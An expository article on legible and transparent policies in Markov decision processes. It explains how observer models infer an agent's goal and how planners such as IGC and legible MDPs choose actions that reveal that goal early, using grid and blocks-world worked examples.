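# Legible and Transparent Policies in Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning

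## What does it mean for a policy to be legible?

A legible policy is a rule for choosing actions that lets an observer tell, early and with confidence, which goal an agent is pursuing. The idea comes from research on robots that work beside people. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. The direct paths to the bottles are similar for most of their length, so a person across the table can't tell until late in the movement which bottle the robot will take. If the arm curves slightly away from the other bottle, the person can tell sooner, though the arm's path is slightly longer.

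Researchers later extended the idea from single movements to tasks with many decisions. In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, Miura and Zilberstein give the example of a self-driving car near a crosswalk. Driving up fast and braking late saves time, but a pedestrian may feel unsafe. Slowing down earlier shows the pedestrian that the car is going to stop.

Decisions like these often have uncertain outcomes, which changes what has to be legible. A robot arm mostly goes where its planner sends it, so one legible path is enough. A car in traffic can end up in situations outside any single planned path, and it needs to make a legible choice in each of them. In the theory of sequential decisions, a rule that covers every situation is called a policy.

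### Decisions, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after that action. A discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates MDPs with golf: the state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a club and a type of shot, where the ball lands is uncertain, and every stroke has a reward of −1.

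A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent policy may also take account of how the agent got there. The value of a state, V*(s), is the best total reward the agent can expect from there on. The Q-value is the same quantity with the next action already fixed:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

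An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in each state. When an agent might have any of several goals, each goal θ has its own rewards and therefore its own Q-values, Q*(s, a | θ). The set of candidate goals is Θ, and the agent's true goal is θ*.

An agent starts at (0,0) on an open grid and can step Left, Right, Up or Down. Each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. Goal A is at (−2,3) and goal B is at (2,3), so each is five steps away. If the agent is heading for A, Left and Up each begin a shortest path and have a Q-value of −5. Right and Down have a Q-value of −7 because the agent wastes one step and needs another to undo it. For goal B, the values of Left and Right swap. Up has a Q-value of −5 for either goal, so an observer who sees the agent step Up learns nothing about which goal it is heading for.

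### How an observer infers the goal

Baker and colleagues expressed this intuition mathematically. They started from a principle in philosophy and psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, given what those others believe about the world. An observer with this expectation can infer an agent's goal by planning in reverse, working out what the agent would do under each possible goal and then finding the goal that best fits what it did. In the researchers' experiments with animated figures moving through simple mazes, this calculation predicted people's guesses about the figures' goals well.

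Nobody acts perfectly, so the model observer expects better actions to be more likely without ruling out worse ones. The usual form is the softmax rule:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q*(s, a | θ)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′ | θ)), summed over all actions a′.

The parameter β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to make good choices. At β = 0 the observer expects the agent to act at random, and as β grows the observer increasingly expects it to choose optimally. With β = 1 on the grid, the observer expects an agent going to A to step Left with probability 0.44, Up with 0.44, and Right or Down with 0.06 each. It expects an agent going to B to step Left with probability 0.06.

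The observer then updates a belief b, the probability given to each candidate goal, by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = T(s, a, s′ | θ) P(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ T(s, a, s′ | θ′) P(a | s, θ′) b(θ′), summed over all goals θ′.

If the goal does not affect how the world responds to an action, as on the grid, the T terms cancel and only the choice of action counts as evidence. If the observer starts at 50–50, one step Left raises the belief in A to 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.06) = 0.88, while one step Up leaves it at 0.50. The table follows two five-step routes to A.

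| Step | Sideways first | Belief in A | Upwards first | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.88 | Up | 0.50 |
| 2 | Left | 0.98 | Up | 0.50 |
| 3 | Up | 0.99 | Up | 0.50 |
| 4 | Up | 0.99 | Left | 0.88 |
| 5 | Up | 0.996 | Left | 0.98 |

Both routes are optimal, with a cost of 5, so an agent that optimizes only for its task has no reason to prefer one over the other. But on the upwards route, an observer gets no hint until the fourth step. The size of the hint depends on β. After one step Left, the observer's belief in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)), which is 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.98 at β = 2, so an observer who assumes the agent is more skilled infers more from each move.

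The same inference works without a short list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of recovering an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Guess what I'm doing* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2022) describes one version, in which a learner receives N state-action pairs and searches for the reward r that makes them most likely. The learner does this by maximising the product of exp(η Q*(s, a | r)) / Z over all pairs, where η plays the role of β and Z is a normalising constant. A legible agent already has its reward, and chooses behaviour from which an observer can recover it.

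### Legible and predictable motion

Robotics research approached legibility through single movements. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, proposed mathematical models of legibility and predictability, two properties that others tended to conflate, and reported experiments in which they conflicted. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in the fuller account *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define legible motion as motion that "enables an observer to quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". They define predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two properties therefore rely on inferences in opposite directions, from action to goal and from goal to action.

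They compare this to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when somebody else has to read the page. In a diary they fall back on habit, and a friend who opened it would expect their usual scrawl, which is predictable but hard to read.

To turn the definition into a number, Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects movements with a low cost C, for instance short ones. Write V_G(Q) for the least cost of getting from point Q to goal G. After a snippet of movement from the start S to Q, the probability of a goal is

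P(G | snippet) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[snippet] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

Here, the belief in a goal G depends on the detour, which is the extra cost of reaching G by way of the snippet instead of directly. A goal stays plausible as long as its detour is small. On the grid, with path length as the cost, one step Left is no detour for A and a detour of 2 for B. The belief in A becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88, as before, and two steps Left give 0.98. After that, the two observers differ slightly. Under the path formula, the upward steps that follow leave the belief at 0.98, because from there they lie on a shortest path to either goal. The softmax observer, who compares each action with its alternatives, moves to 0.99, because Up is now the only good step towards A but one of two good steps towards B.

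The legibility score of a whole movement is then the average probability of the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | snippet up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, for instance with f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration and G* the true goal.

Over five discrete steps with weights 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the sideways route scores 0.94 and the upwards route scores 0.54 with either observer.

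On the grid, several paths tie for shortest, and the legible route is one of them. A reaching arm usually has only one most efficient path. Where two objects lie close together, that path is ambiguous, so the arm has to leave it to make its goal clear. Dragan and Srinivasa planned two reaches for a two-armed robot called HERB. The direct reach scored higher on predictability (0.54 against 0.42), and the exaggerated reach scored higher on legibility (0.67 against 0.63). These scores come from their own model, and the gap in legibility is small. The exaggeration resulted from maximising the legibility score and was not explicitly programmed.

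### Why one trajectory is not enough

Everything so far treats behaviour as a path that the agent can follow as planned. Miura and Zilberstein (2020) pointed out in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* that earlier work on legibility made this assumption, which doesn't hold in tasks such as driving.

In a maze that Miura and Zilberstein use for illustration, an agent that tries to move in one direction veers to the left of it with probability 0.15 and to the right with probability 0.15. Under the same rule on the grid, the plan "Left, Left, Up, Up, Up" has a probability of only 0.7 to the fifth power, about 0.17, of unfolding as written. If the first step veers upwards, the agent lands at (0,1), and following the rest of the list takes it to (−1,4), so it misses the goal. The list doesn't specify an action for (0,1), so it can't supply an efficient step there, let alone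 a clear one.

A policy also specifies what to do after a slip. In any cell between the two goals' columns and no higher than the goals, one legible policy for goal A is to step Left until the agent reaches A's column, then step Up. Without slips, each step lies on a shortest path to A, and until the agent reaches A's column, it picks the step that an agent heading for B would be least likely to take. If a slip moves the agent up or back to the right, the same rule applies from where it lands. Slips change the Q-values a little, and a planner would recompute them, but the policy keeps the same form.

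Zeng, Pan and colleagues argue in *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people sometimes cannot understand what an agent intends when its policy maximises expected reward in an uncertain environment. In a maze example from Faria and colleagues, an optimal policy may lead the agent to goal B through goal A, so anyone watching the early moves would guess the wrong goal. Another policy takes an equally short path but moves away from A as soon as it can.

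Uncertain outcomes also make a robot's intentions harder to infer, because people see where it goes but not which way it was trying to go. If it veers towards the wrong goal by accident, an onlooker may think it chose to. Faria and colleagues avoided this problem in their test maze by having a failed action, which happens 15% of the time, leave the robot where it was. This keeps the environment uncertain without letting accidents mislead anyone, but it also makes the problem easier than when the robot can veer, and results from one version don't automatically carry over to the other.

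### Three choices

There is no single formula for a policy's legibility. A designer must decide how the observer reasons, what counts as understanding, and how much task performance the agent may sacrifice for legibility. Miura and Zilberstein's framework keeps the observer's belief separate from the reward for that belief, so a designer can change either without changing the other.

The softmax observer is the usual model of how people reason, mostly because it is simple and Baker and colleagues' evidence supports it. It assumes a fixed list of goals, so on the grid it must divide all its belief between A and B, however oddly the agent behaves. One remedy is to add a third candidate, an agent that acts at random. With a third of the prior on each of A, B and "random", one step Left raises the belief in A to only 0.59, and a second raises it to 0.75. The observer also assumes the agent doesn't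 know it is being watched. An observer who knew that the agent was trying to be clear would treat a single step Left as almost conclusive evidence for A.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, raise a more basic objection to the softmax rule. To apply it, an observer needs the Q-values, which means solving the whole task for every candidate goal. They find it implausible that people do this, and for large problems no machine could either. Random noise in the choice of actions also fails to describe the mistakes that planners make. In one of their examples, an agent uses its first key to get nearer to a gem, doesn't notice that it needs two other keys, and gets stuck. People can still see what it wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model an agent that searches for a plan with a limited budget, carries out the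 partial plan, and searches again. Only tests with people can show whether a simpler observer model is accurate enough for an agent that is trying to be legible.

How much better one route looks depends on the measure of success. The two routes on the grid end with almost the same belief in A, 0.996 and 0.98, but the agent takes only 2 steps on the sideways route before that belief passes 0.9, against 5 on the other. Dragan and Srinivasa's weighted average also rewards early clarity, but it sets no threshold for when the observer has understood. Another option is to penalize the agent at every step by the distance between the observer's belief and the truth. After one step, the Euclidean distance is 0.17 for Left and 0.71 for Up. A planner that uses this penalty has to track the observer's belief as it plans, because the reward depends on it.

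In the grid example, legibility doesn't worsen the agent's performance, because the agent needs it only to break ties. Miura and Zilberstein's 2020 paper gives an example where it does. An agent stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS, and each time it puts a block down there is a 0.1 chance that the block falls on the table. The efficient first move is to unstack the S, which is equally sensible for both words. The most legible policy for ARMS starts by putting the R on top of the A, which makes RAMS harder to spell. They note that a policy that maximises legibility alone can be arbitrarily worse at the task than an optimal one. In another of their examples, a car that optimises only for showing it won't yield may fail to stop when the car in front slows down.

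Their remedy is to let the agent choose, in each state, only actions whose Q-value is within δ of the best one. On the grid every wasted step loses exactly 2, so for any δ below 2 the agent keeps to shortest paths and picks the clearest among them. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* instead limits the total cost of the movement, which also guards against misleading legibility scores. In a scene with two goals, their optimiser could keep raising the score indefinitely by pushing the path further out, but real viewers would eventually stop comparing the two goals and start to suspect that the robot is broken or doing something else entirely. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore trust the score only for movements whose cost stays below the limit.

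## How can a planner reveal its goal as early as possible?

To reveal its goal early, an agent needs a rule for deciding when the observer has understood it. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that acts until a model observer favours its true goal by a set margin, and that tries to reach this point quickly. They call this transparent planning.

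People often reveal their goals early through their actions. Two people who meet in a corridor avoid a collision if one of them moves early to the side she means to pass on. She could also say which side she is taking, but speech needs a shared language, and a person supervising a team of robots couldn't follow them if they all announced their intentions aloud. Acting clearly only requires that the actor and the observer agree on what natural behaviour looks like.

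MacNally and colleagues work mostly in classical planning, where every action has known preconditions and a certain effect, so uncertain outcomes play no part in their tests. Their task consists of a starting state, the available actions, a set of candidate goals, a prior probability for each goal, and a rule that turns the actions seen so far into an observer's belief. The agent succeeds when

b(θ*) ≥ 1/|Θ| + the highest belief in any other goal.

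With two goals, this means a belief of at least 0.75 in the true one. With more goals, the required belief is lower. With ten, 0.19 is enough if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine. MacNally and colleagues considered a simpler condition, that the true goal be among the most probable. But if all goals start out equally likely, the agent meets that condition before it has moved.

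### The observer

The planner's model of the observer comes from Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. The softmax observer judges each action by its Q-value. Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser judges the whole sequence of observed actions, O, by running an ordinary planner twice for each goal. One run finds the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations, c(θ, O). The other finds the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't fit them, c(θ, Ō). The probability of the observations given a goal is then

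P(O | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(β [c(θ, O) − c(θ, Ō)])),

and Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a belief. If fitting the observations costs nothing extra, the value is 1/2. It falls towards 0 as the observations become a bigger detour. (MacNally and colleagues print the formula with the difference reversed, but their description in words matches the version here.)

On the grid with β = 1, a plan for A costs 5 whether or not it starts with Left, so a first step Left has probability 0.5 under A. A plan for B costs 7 if it starts with Left and 5 otherwise, so the same step has probability 0.12 under B. After that step, the belief in A is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12) = 0.81. A second step Left raises it to 0.97, where it stays while the agent walks up to A.

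An older recogniser, proposed in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), keeps a goal only if some optimal plan for that goal fits the observations. On the grid, one step Left rules out B and one step Down rules out both goals, so a single mistake can leave the recogniser with no goal that explains the agent's behaviour.

The cost c(θ, Ō) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan for θ that does not fit the observations, so it depends on what counts as fitting. Every plan for A includes a Left step, so if any plan containing a Left fits the observation, no plan for A fails to fit it and the cost is infinite. MacNally and colleagues avoid this by counting a plan as not fitting if any observed action occurs at a different step, and the grid figures above use this definition. To find the lowest-cost plan that does not fit, they take each observed action in turn, keep the actions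 before it, replace it with a different one, and estimate the cost of reaching the goal from there. They make this estimate on a simplified version of the task in which actions never undo earlier effects, which is fast but makes the resulting beliefs approximate.

### Counting steps to a threshold

Miura and Zilberstein describe MacNally and colleagues' measure as the cost the agent accumulates before the belief in its true goal reaches a threshold. This is slightly simpler than the margin rule and lets a designer set the threshold directly. With a threshold of 0.9 on the grid, Ramírez and Geffner's observer gives the same counts as the softmax observer, two steps for the left-first path and five for the up-first path. With a threshold of 0.75, which is the belief the margin rule requires for two goals, the counts are one and four.

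If the softmax observer's β is only 0.5, the belief takes three steps to pass 0.9 on the left-first path. On the up-first path, the belief is 0.88 on reaching A, so it never passes 0.9.

A threshold can also be impossible to reach. Wherever the agent stands, B is at most 4 steps further away than A, so the belief of Ramírez and Geffner's observer stays below 0.983 at β = 1. If a designer set the threshold at 0.99, the agent could keep walking left, past A's column, and raise the belief from 0.97 towards 0.98 without ever reaching 0.99.

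The measure also ignores everything except the moment of crossing. An observer who assigns the true goal a probability of 0.89 just before that moment counts the same as one who assigns it 0.10, which matters if the observer has to act on a guess before then.

### Choosing the next action

MacNally and colleagues' planner, which they named IGC for "implicit goal communication", uses a smoother score while it searches. The reward for each belief is minus its Euclidean distance from certainty in the true goal, and the utility of a sequence of actions is its average reward per step. The planner chooses each action as follows:

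1. From the current state, generate the states that the available actions lead to, and compute the observer's belief in each one.
2. Discard any state that has nothing new about it. A state is new if at least one fact about the world, or one goal's probability rounded to two decimals, hasn't come up earlier in the search.
3. Continue from the remaining state with the highest utility.
4. Stop when a belief meets the margin rule, and return the first action on the way there. If the search runs out of states, return the first action towards the state with the highest utility.
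5. Carry out that action, add it to the observed sequence, and search again.

On the grid, the search ends almost immediately because stepping Left gives beliefs of 0.81 and 0.19, a lead of 0.62, above the required 0.5.

Step 2 keeps the search small because the number of facts and rounded probabilities limits how many states the search can generate. However, the planner may discard a state on the best sequence because each of that state's facts has already appeared in some other state.

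This procedure doesn't make the agent finish its task. MacNally and colleagues accept this, and say that the agent's objective is to communicate its goal, however far this takes it from the goal itself. In one of their examples, a robot has to spell BASH with lettered blocks while the observer thinks it might be spelling HABS. The best plans for both words start by putting the H on the table. The robot picks up the S instead, because only a plan for BASH would start that way, and then spells ASH on top of the B. With no informative moves left, it takes the A off and, if the model observer still isn't convinced, puts it back on. They compare this to an experiment in which an adult repeatedly bumped into a closed cupboard so that a toddler would see that he wanted to put something inside. They suggest that once the observer has understood, the agent could switch to an ordinary planner and finish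 the task.

### Is this a POMDP?

MacNally and colleagues formulate the task as a Goal POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the full state. For example, a robot that doesn't know which room it is in holds a belief over the rooms and updates it using its camera. In a Goal POMDP, the agent tries to reach a belief that meets some condition.

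Transparent planning has a similar structure. The hidden part of the state is a variable for the goal that the observer attributes to the agent, the initial belief is the prior over goals, and the condition is the margin rule. An action never changes the hidden variable, but it changes the probability of each goal according to how well the action fits that goal.

Miura and Zilberstein object that MacNally and colleagues' model isn't a POMDP, because its beliefs don't change through observations. In a POMDP, the acting agent updates its own belief when it observes something. MacNally and colleagues' agent knows its own goal and tracks the observer's belief instead. In their tests, the agent's sensor returns the same empty signal after every action, so the belief changes only through the transition function.

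Miura and Zilberstein show that treating the action as the observation doesn't fix this. When the agent steps Left, nobody can see it step Up, so every observation except Left must have probability 0. But the softmax rule gives Left a probability of only 0.44 under goal A, so the probabilities add up to 0.44 instead of 1.

The objection doesn't affect MacNally and colleagues' results, because they turned the problem into an ordinary search, which they note is possible when the world is fully observable and actions are deterministic. But it does affect which other tools apply. Many POMDP solvers, for instance, assume that rewards are linear in the belief, and a Euclidean distance isn't.

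### Results against an ordinary planner

An ordinary planner might reveal its goal quickly just by pursuing it. MacNally and colleagues therefore compared IGC with LAMA, a fast classical planner that ignores observers, on 184 problems from nine domains. They counted how many actions each planner took before a simulated observer met the margin rule.

IGC always planned for an approximation of the 2010 recogniser with β = 1, but the experiments used three observers. Two were Ramírez and Geffner's recognisers. The third, based on work by Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must contain. It favours goals whose landmarks the agent has already completed. The table gives the average number of actions IGC needed, divided by the number LAMA needed, so values below 1 mean that IGC needed fewer.

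| Domain | 2010 recogniser | 2009 recogniser | Landmark observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Grid navigation | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Block words | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Ticket to Ride (board game) | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Grid with obstacles | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Rover | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.78 |
| Intrusion detection | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.92 |
| Kitchen | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
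| Campus | 0.85 | 0.83 | 1.34 |

With the 2010 recogniser, IGC was faster than LAMA on 141 of the 184 problems and slower on 1, and they tied on the rest. Where IGC was faster, its average lead was 5.1 steps in grid navigation, 2.7 in block words and 1 in the rover domain. IGC took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to choose an action.

With the landmark observer, IGC was faster on only 30 problems and LAMA on 56. MacNally and colleagues attribute this to IGC repeating informative moves, as in the BASH example. Stacking the same block twice doesn't complete a new landmark. LAMA, by contrast, uses landmarks to guide its search. The researchers write that IGC overfits observers who reason about costs. An agent that plans for the wrong kind of observer can therefore be harder to read than one that ignores observers. The study didn't include people, so the results don't show which of the three observers people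 resemble.

The counts also stop when the simulated observer is convinced, so a ratio of 0.52 doesn't mean that the agent finished its task sooner. MacNally and colleagues don't report how many more actions it would have needed to finish.

### Legible plans from unmodified planners

In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) leave the planner unchanged and choose among the plans it produces. Every plan they consider reaches the true goal, so the agent can't signal its goal forever. The results are older than the date suggests, since an earlier copy has the same tables and cites web pages they last checked in August 2021.

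They measure the distance between the observer's belief over the goals and a distribution that puts probability 1 on the true goal. This distance is the cross-entropy, which here equals −ln b(θ*), where b(θ*) is the probability the observer gives to the true goal. A belief of 0.88 gives a distance of 0.13, and a belief of 0.5 gives 0.69. They compute legibility after every step of a plan and take a weighted average. The weights can favour early steps, but in the experiments all steps counted equally.

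For each goal, their observer divides the cost of an optimal plan by the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions, and it treats goals with a higher ratio as more probable. After one step Left on the grid, the ratio is 1 for A and 5/7, or 0.71, for B. If B were 50 steps away, the same step would give B a ratio of 50/52, or 0.96, and the observer would learn much less from it. Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser uses the difference in cost instead, which is 2 for B at either distance.

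The method first uses an existing planner to find up to k different plans for the true goal, with each new search forbidding the plans already found. A translation function then converts each plan into the observer's view of the task. Finally, the method picks the plan with the highest value of legibility − γ × length, where a larger γ penalizes length more.

The translation is needed because the observer may understand the task differently. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that doesn't show the obstacles the robot has detected. The robot uses the commander's map to judge how clearly a route reveals its goal, but uses its own map to calculate the route's cost.

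Persiani and Hellström tested the method on ten problems from each of nine domains, with four candidate goals per problem. The table shows their results for k = 200 and an observer who sees every action. The gain is the legibility of the chosen plan divided by that of the optimal plan, and length is also relative to the optimal plan. (The caption in the paper swaps the two labels, but its formulas and text make clear which is which.)

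| Domain | Gain, γ = 0 | Length, γ = 0 | Gain, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks world | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Satellite | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Miconic (lift) | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
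| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gains are most useful for comparing domains. A gain of 2 doesn't mean that the observer's belief doubles. Cross-entropy gets smaller as the belief improves, and the paper doesn't explain how it turns cross-entropy into a score where larger is better.

Campus has the best trade-off, with a gain of 1.32 for plans 10% longer. The big gains in logistics and blocks world come from loops that raise the score but make plans three to six times as long as necessary. Setting γ to 0.01 removes much of this extra length, and at γ = 0.1 no domain gains more than 8%.

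Legibility hardly improves in three domains. The grid plans are 35% longer but only 3% more legible, and the lift plans are 20% longer but only 8% more legible. In intrusion detection, the method finds no plan more legible than the optimal one, although Persiani and Hellström write that they could always increase legibility by making plans longer. Even when observers miss some of the actions, legibility in these three domains improves by at most 17%.

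IGC did better on intrusion detection, where the 2010 recogniser identified its goal sooner than LAMA's on 19 of 23 problems. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because IGC doesn't have to reach the goal, while Persiani and Hellström compare only complete plans. LAMA also doesn't guarantee the shortest plan, so it may have been easier to beat than the optimal plans in their study. Persiani and Hellström suspect that the gain depends on whether a domain's actions are specific to one goal or useful for all of them, but they conclude that it is hard to predict for a new domain.

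## How does a planner take account of an observer's changing beliefs?

A planner can take account of an observer's changing beliefs by treating them as part of the agent's situation, alongside facts such as its position. MacNally and colleagues' planner also tracked a model observer's belief, but only along the action sequences it was searching, and in worlds where actions never fail. When actions can fail, the agent needs a policy that covers every state it might land in and every belief the observer might hold by then. In 2020, Miura and Zilberstein showed how to find such a policy by turning the agent's task into a larger MDP, which they call a legible MDP, and solving that.

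### The legible MDP

The construction starts from an MDP for each candidate goal, a prior over the goals, and a softmax observer with some β. The legible MDP then has these parts:

- A state is a pair ⟨s, b⟩, where s is the agent's physical state and b is the observer's belief.
- The actions are the ones the agent already had.
- An action changes s according to the transition probabilities for the true goal, and Bayes' rule then turns b into b′. For a given s, a and s′, only one b′ is possible.
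- The reward for each step is −dist(b′, b*), where b* is the belief that gives the true goal a probability of 1.
- The process starts in the agent's initial state with the observer's prior.

On the grid, an agent heading for A starts at ⟨(0,0), 0.50⟩, where the second entry is the observer's belief that its goal is A. Stepping Left takes it to ⟨(−1,0), 0.88⟩ and stepping Up takes it to ⟨(0,1), 0.50⟩, so Left earns the higher reward. The sideways and upwards routes tie in the original task, but in the legible MDP the sideways route earns −0.23 over all five steps without discounting, and the upwards route earns −2.32.

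If the agent can slip, a step Left leads to one of three cells, (−1,0), (0,1) or (0,−1). The observer's new belief is the same in all three, because she sees which way the agent tried to go and the chance of a slip doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

A legible MDP is still an MDP, so it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. That state includes the observer's belief, which sums up everything the observer has seen, so in the original task the same policy depends on the agent's history.

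The designer can choose any distance. Miura and Zilberstein use the Euclidean distance throughout and mention the Kullback–Leibler divergence as an alternative, which here is the same as Persiani and Hellström's −ln b(θ*). The two differ most when the observer thinks the true goal is unlikely. If she gives it a probability of 0.01 and there are two goals, the Euclidean distance is 1.40, close to its maximum of 1.41. The divergence is 4.6 and has no upper limit, so an agent that uses it will do more to avoid giving a false impression.

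The observer's belief never reaches certainty while the agent is on its way, because the softmax rule gives every action some probability under every goal. Miura and Zilberstein describe a version in which the agent can take a "declare" action, which works only at its goal and ends the task. An agent heading for B can't declare at A, so a declaration at A raises the belief in A to 1. This requires the observer to have given A some probability at the start, since otherwise Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero.

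### The same place, a different best action

Miura and Zilberstein note that the best policy in a legible MDP depends on what the observer currently believes. To see why, suppose the grid has a third goal, C, at (−2,−3), so that Left begins a shortest path to A or C, and Up begins a shortest path to A or B. The agent is heading for A and has reached (0,0) in one step, from the cell to the right or the cell below. The observer initially considered all three goals equally likely, and β is 1.

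| How the agent reached (0,0) | Belief in A, B, C | Belief in A after Left | Belief in A after Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, from (1,0) | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Up, from (0,−1) | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The agent stands in the same cell and has the same goal in both rows. In the first row the observer has nearly ruled out B but can't tell A from C, so the agent should step Up. In the second row she can't tell A from B, so it should step Left. A policy that gives one action per cell will be wrong in one of these cases.

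With two goals, the most informative next step is the same whatever the observer believes, but its value depends on that belief. If the belief in A is 0.50, a step that is good for A and bad for B lowers the distance by 0.54. If the belief is 0.98, the same kind of step lowers it by 0.02. An agent that also counts the cost of its actions might therefore take a detour early on and skip it later.

### Spelling ARMS or RAMS

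In the Stochastic Blocks World example, a block may fall as the agent stacks it, and every action has a cost of 1. When the goal is ARMS, Miura and Zilberstein's legible agent first puts R on A, while the efficient agent first unstacks S.

To see why, suppose that A, R and M start on the table with S on top of M, and that words read from the top of the tower down. Both words need S at the bottom and M above it, so their efficient plans start with the same four actions. Putting R on A doesn't help build either word. But someone building ARMS will move R before needing A anyway, while someone building RAMS needs A first and would have to clear R off it, which takes two more actions. The table shows the observer's belief in ARMS with β = 1 if no block falls.

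| Action | Efficient plan | Belief in ARMS | Legible opening | Belief in ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up S | 0.50 | Pick up R | 0.50 |
| 2 | Put S on the table | 0.50 | Stack R on A | 0.79 |
| 3 | Pick up M | 0.50 | Pick up S | 0.87 |
| 4 | Stack M on S | 0.50 | Put S on the table | 0.87 |
| 5 | Pick up R | 0.88 | Pick up M | 0.92 |
| 6 | Stack R on M | 0.98 | Stack M on S | 0.92 |
| 7 | Pick up A | 0.997 | Pick up R | 0.92 |
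| 8 | Stack A on R | above 0.99 | Stack R on M | 0.99 |

The legible plan takes ten actions instead of eight. Picking up S gives the observer no information in the efficient plan, but once R is on A, it raises the belief from 0.79 to 0.87. An agent building RAMS would have been just as likely to take R off A at that point, so leaving it there is further evidence for ARMS. Over ten actions, the distances between belief and truth add up to about 1.8 for the legible opening and 3.0 for the efficient plan. The gain looks much smaller by the threshold measure, since the belief passes 0.9 after five actions instead of six.

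If R falls when the agent tries to stack it on A, the blocks are back where they started, but the observer's belief in ARMS is now 0.79 because the observer saw the attempt. Trying again would raise that belief to 0.93, a smaller gain than from the first attempt. The planner can take this into account only because the state includes the observer's belief.

### Observer-aware MDPs

A year later, Miura and Zilberstein generalised this model to the observer-aware MDP (OAMDP). An OAMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and initial state of an ordinary MDP, and three further parts:

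- Θ is a finite set of types. A type may be a goal, but it may also be an intention or a capability.
- B is a function that takes the history of states and actions so far and returns the belief the observer is assumed to hold.
- R(s, a, b) is the reward, which may depend on the belief in any way.

B can be any function, so the softmax observer, Dragan and Srinivasa's detour formula and Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser all fit. This generality has a price. On a grid with four actions there are over a million sequences of ten actions, and an arbitrary B could assign a different belief to each of them. Miura and Zilberstein therefore single out the case of a Bayesian observer, whose belief follows

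b′(θ) ∝ P̂r(s′, a | s, θ) × b(θ).

P̂r is the observer's estimate of the probability that an agent of type θ would take action a in state s and end up in s′. The hat marks it as her model, which may be wrong about the world. With such an observer, the agent only needs to remember the pair ⟨s, b⟩, and the problem again becomes an MDP over these pairs (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025, *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*). There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so some solvers round them to a grid, including those in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024).

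In the crosswalk example, the type is whether a self-driving car is aware of a pedestrian, rather than the car's goal, so Θ = {Aware, NotAware}. An aware car plans with a penalty of 1,000 for a collision, and an unaware car plans without this penalty. Each step also has a penalty of 1 if the car drives at its preferred speed and 5 otherwise. An unaware car has no reason to slow down, so braking is evidence of awareness, and the most legible policy is to brake immediately until the car stops. Miura and Zilberstein set β to 0.25 here because the values differ much more than in their other examples. The pedestrian then expects an action that is 4 points worse to be 2.7 times less likely, compared with 55 times less likely if β were 1.

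The agent's actions may also include messages. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) lets the agent send a signal, such as flashing its headlights, while it acts, usually for a small penalty. The observer treats signals as fallible evidence. In the experiments, the observer expects a true message with probability 0.4, a false one with probability 0.1, and no message otherwise.

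### What other rewards produce

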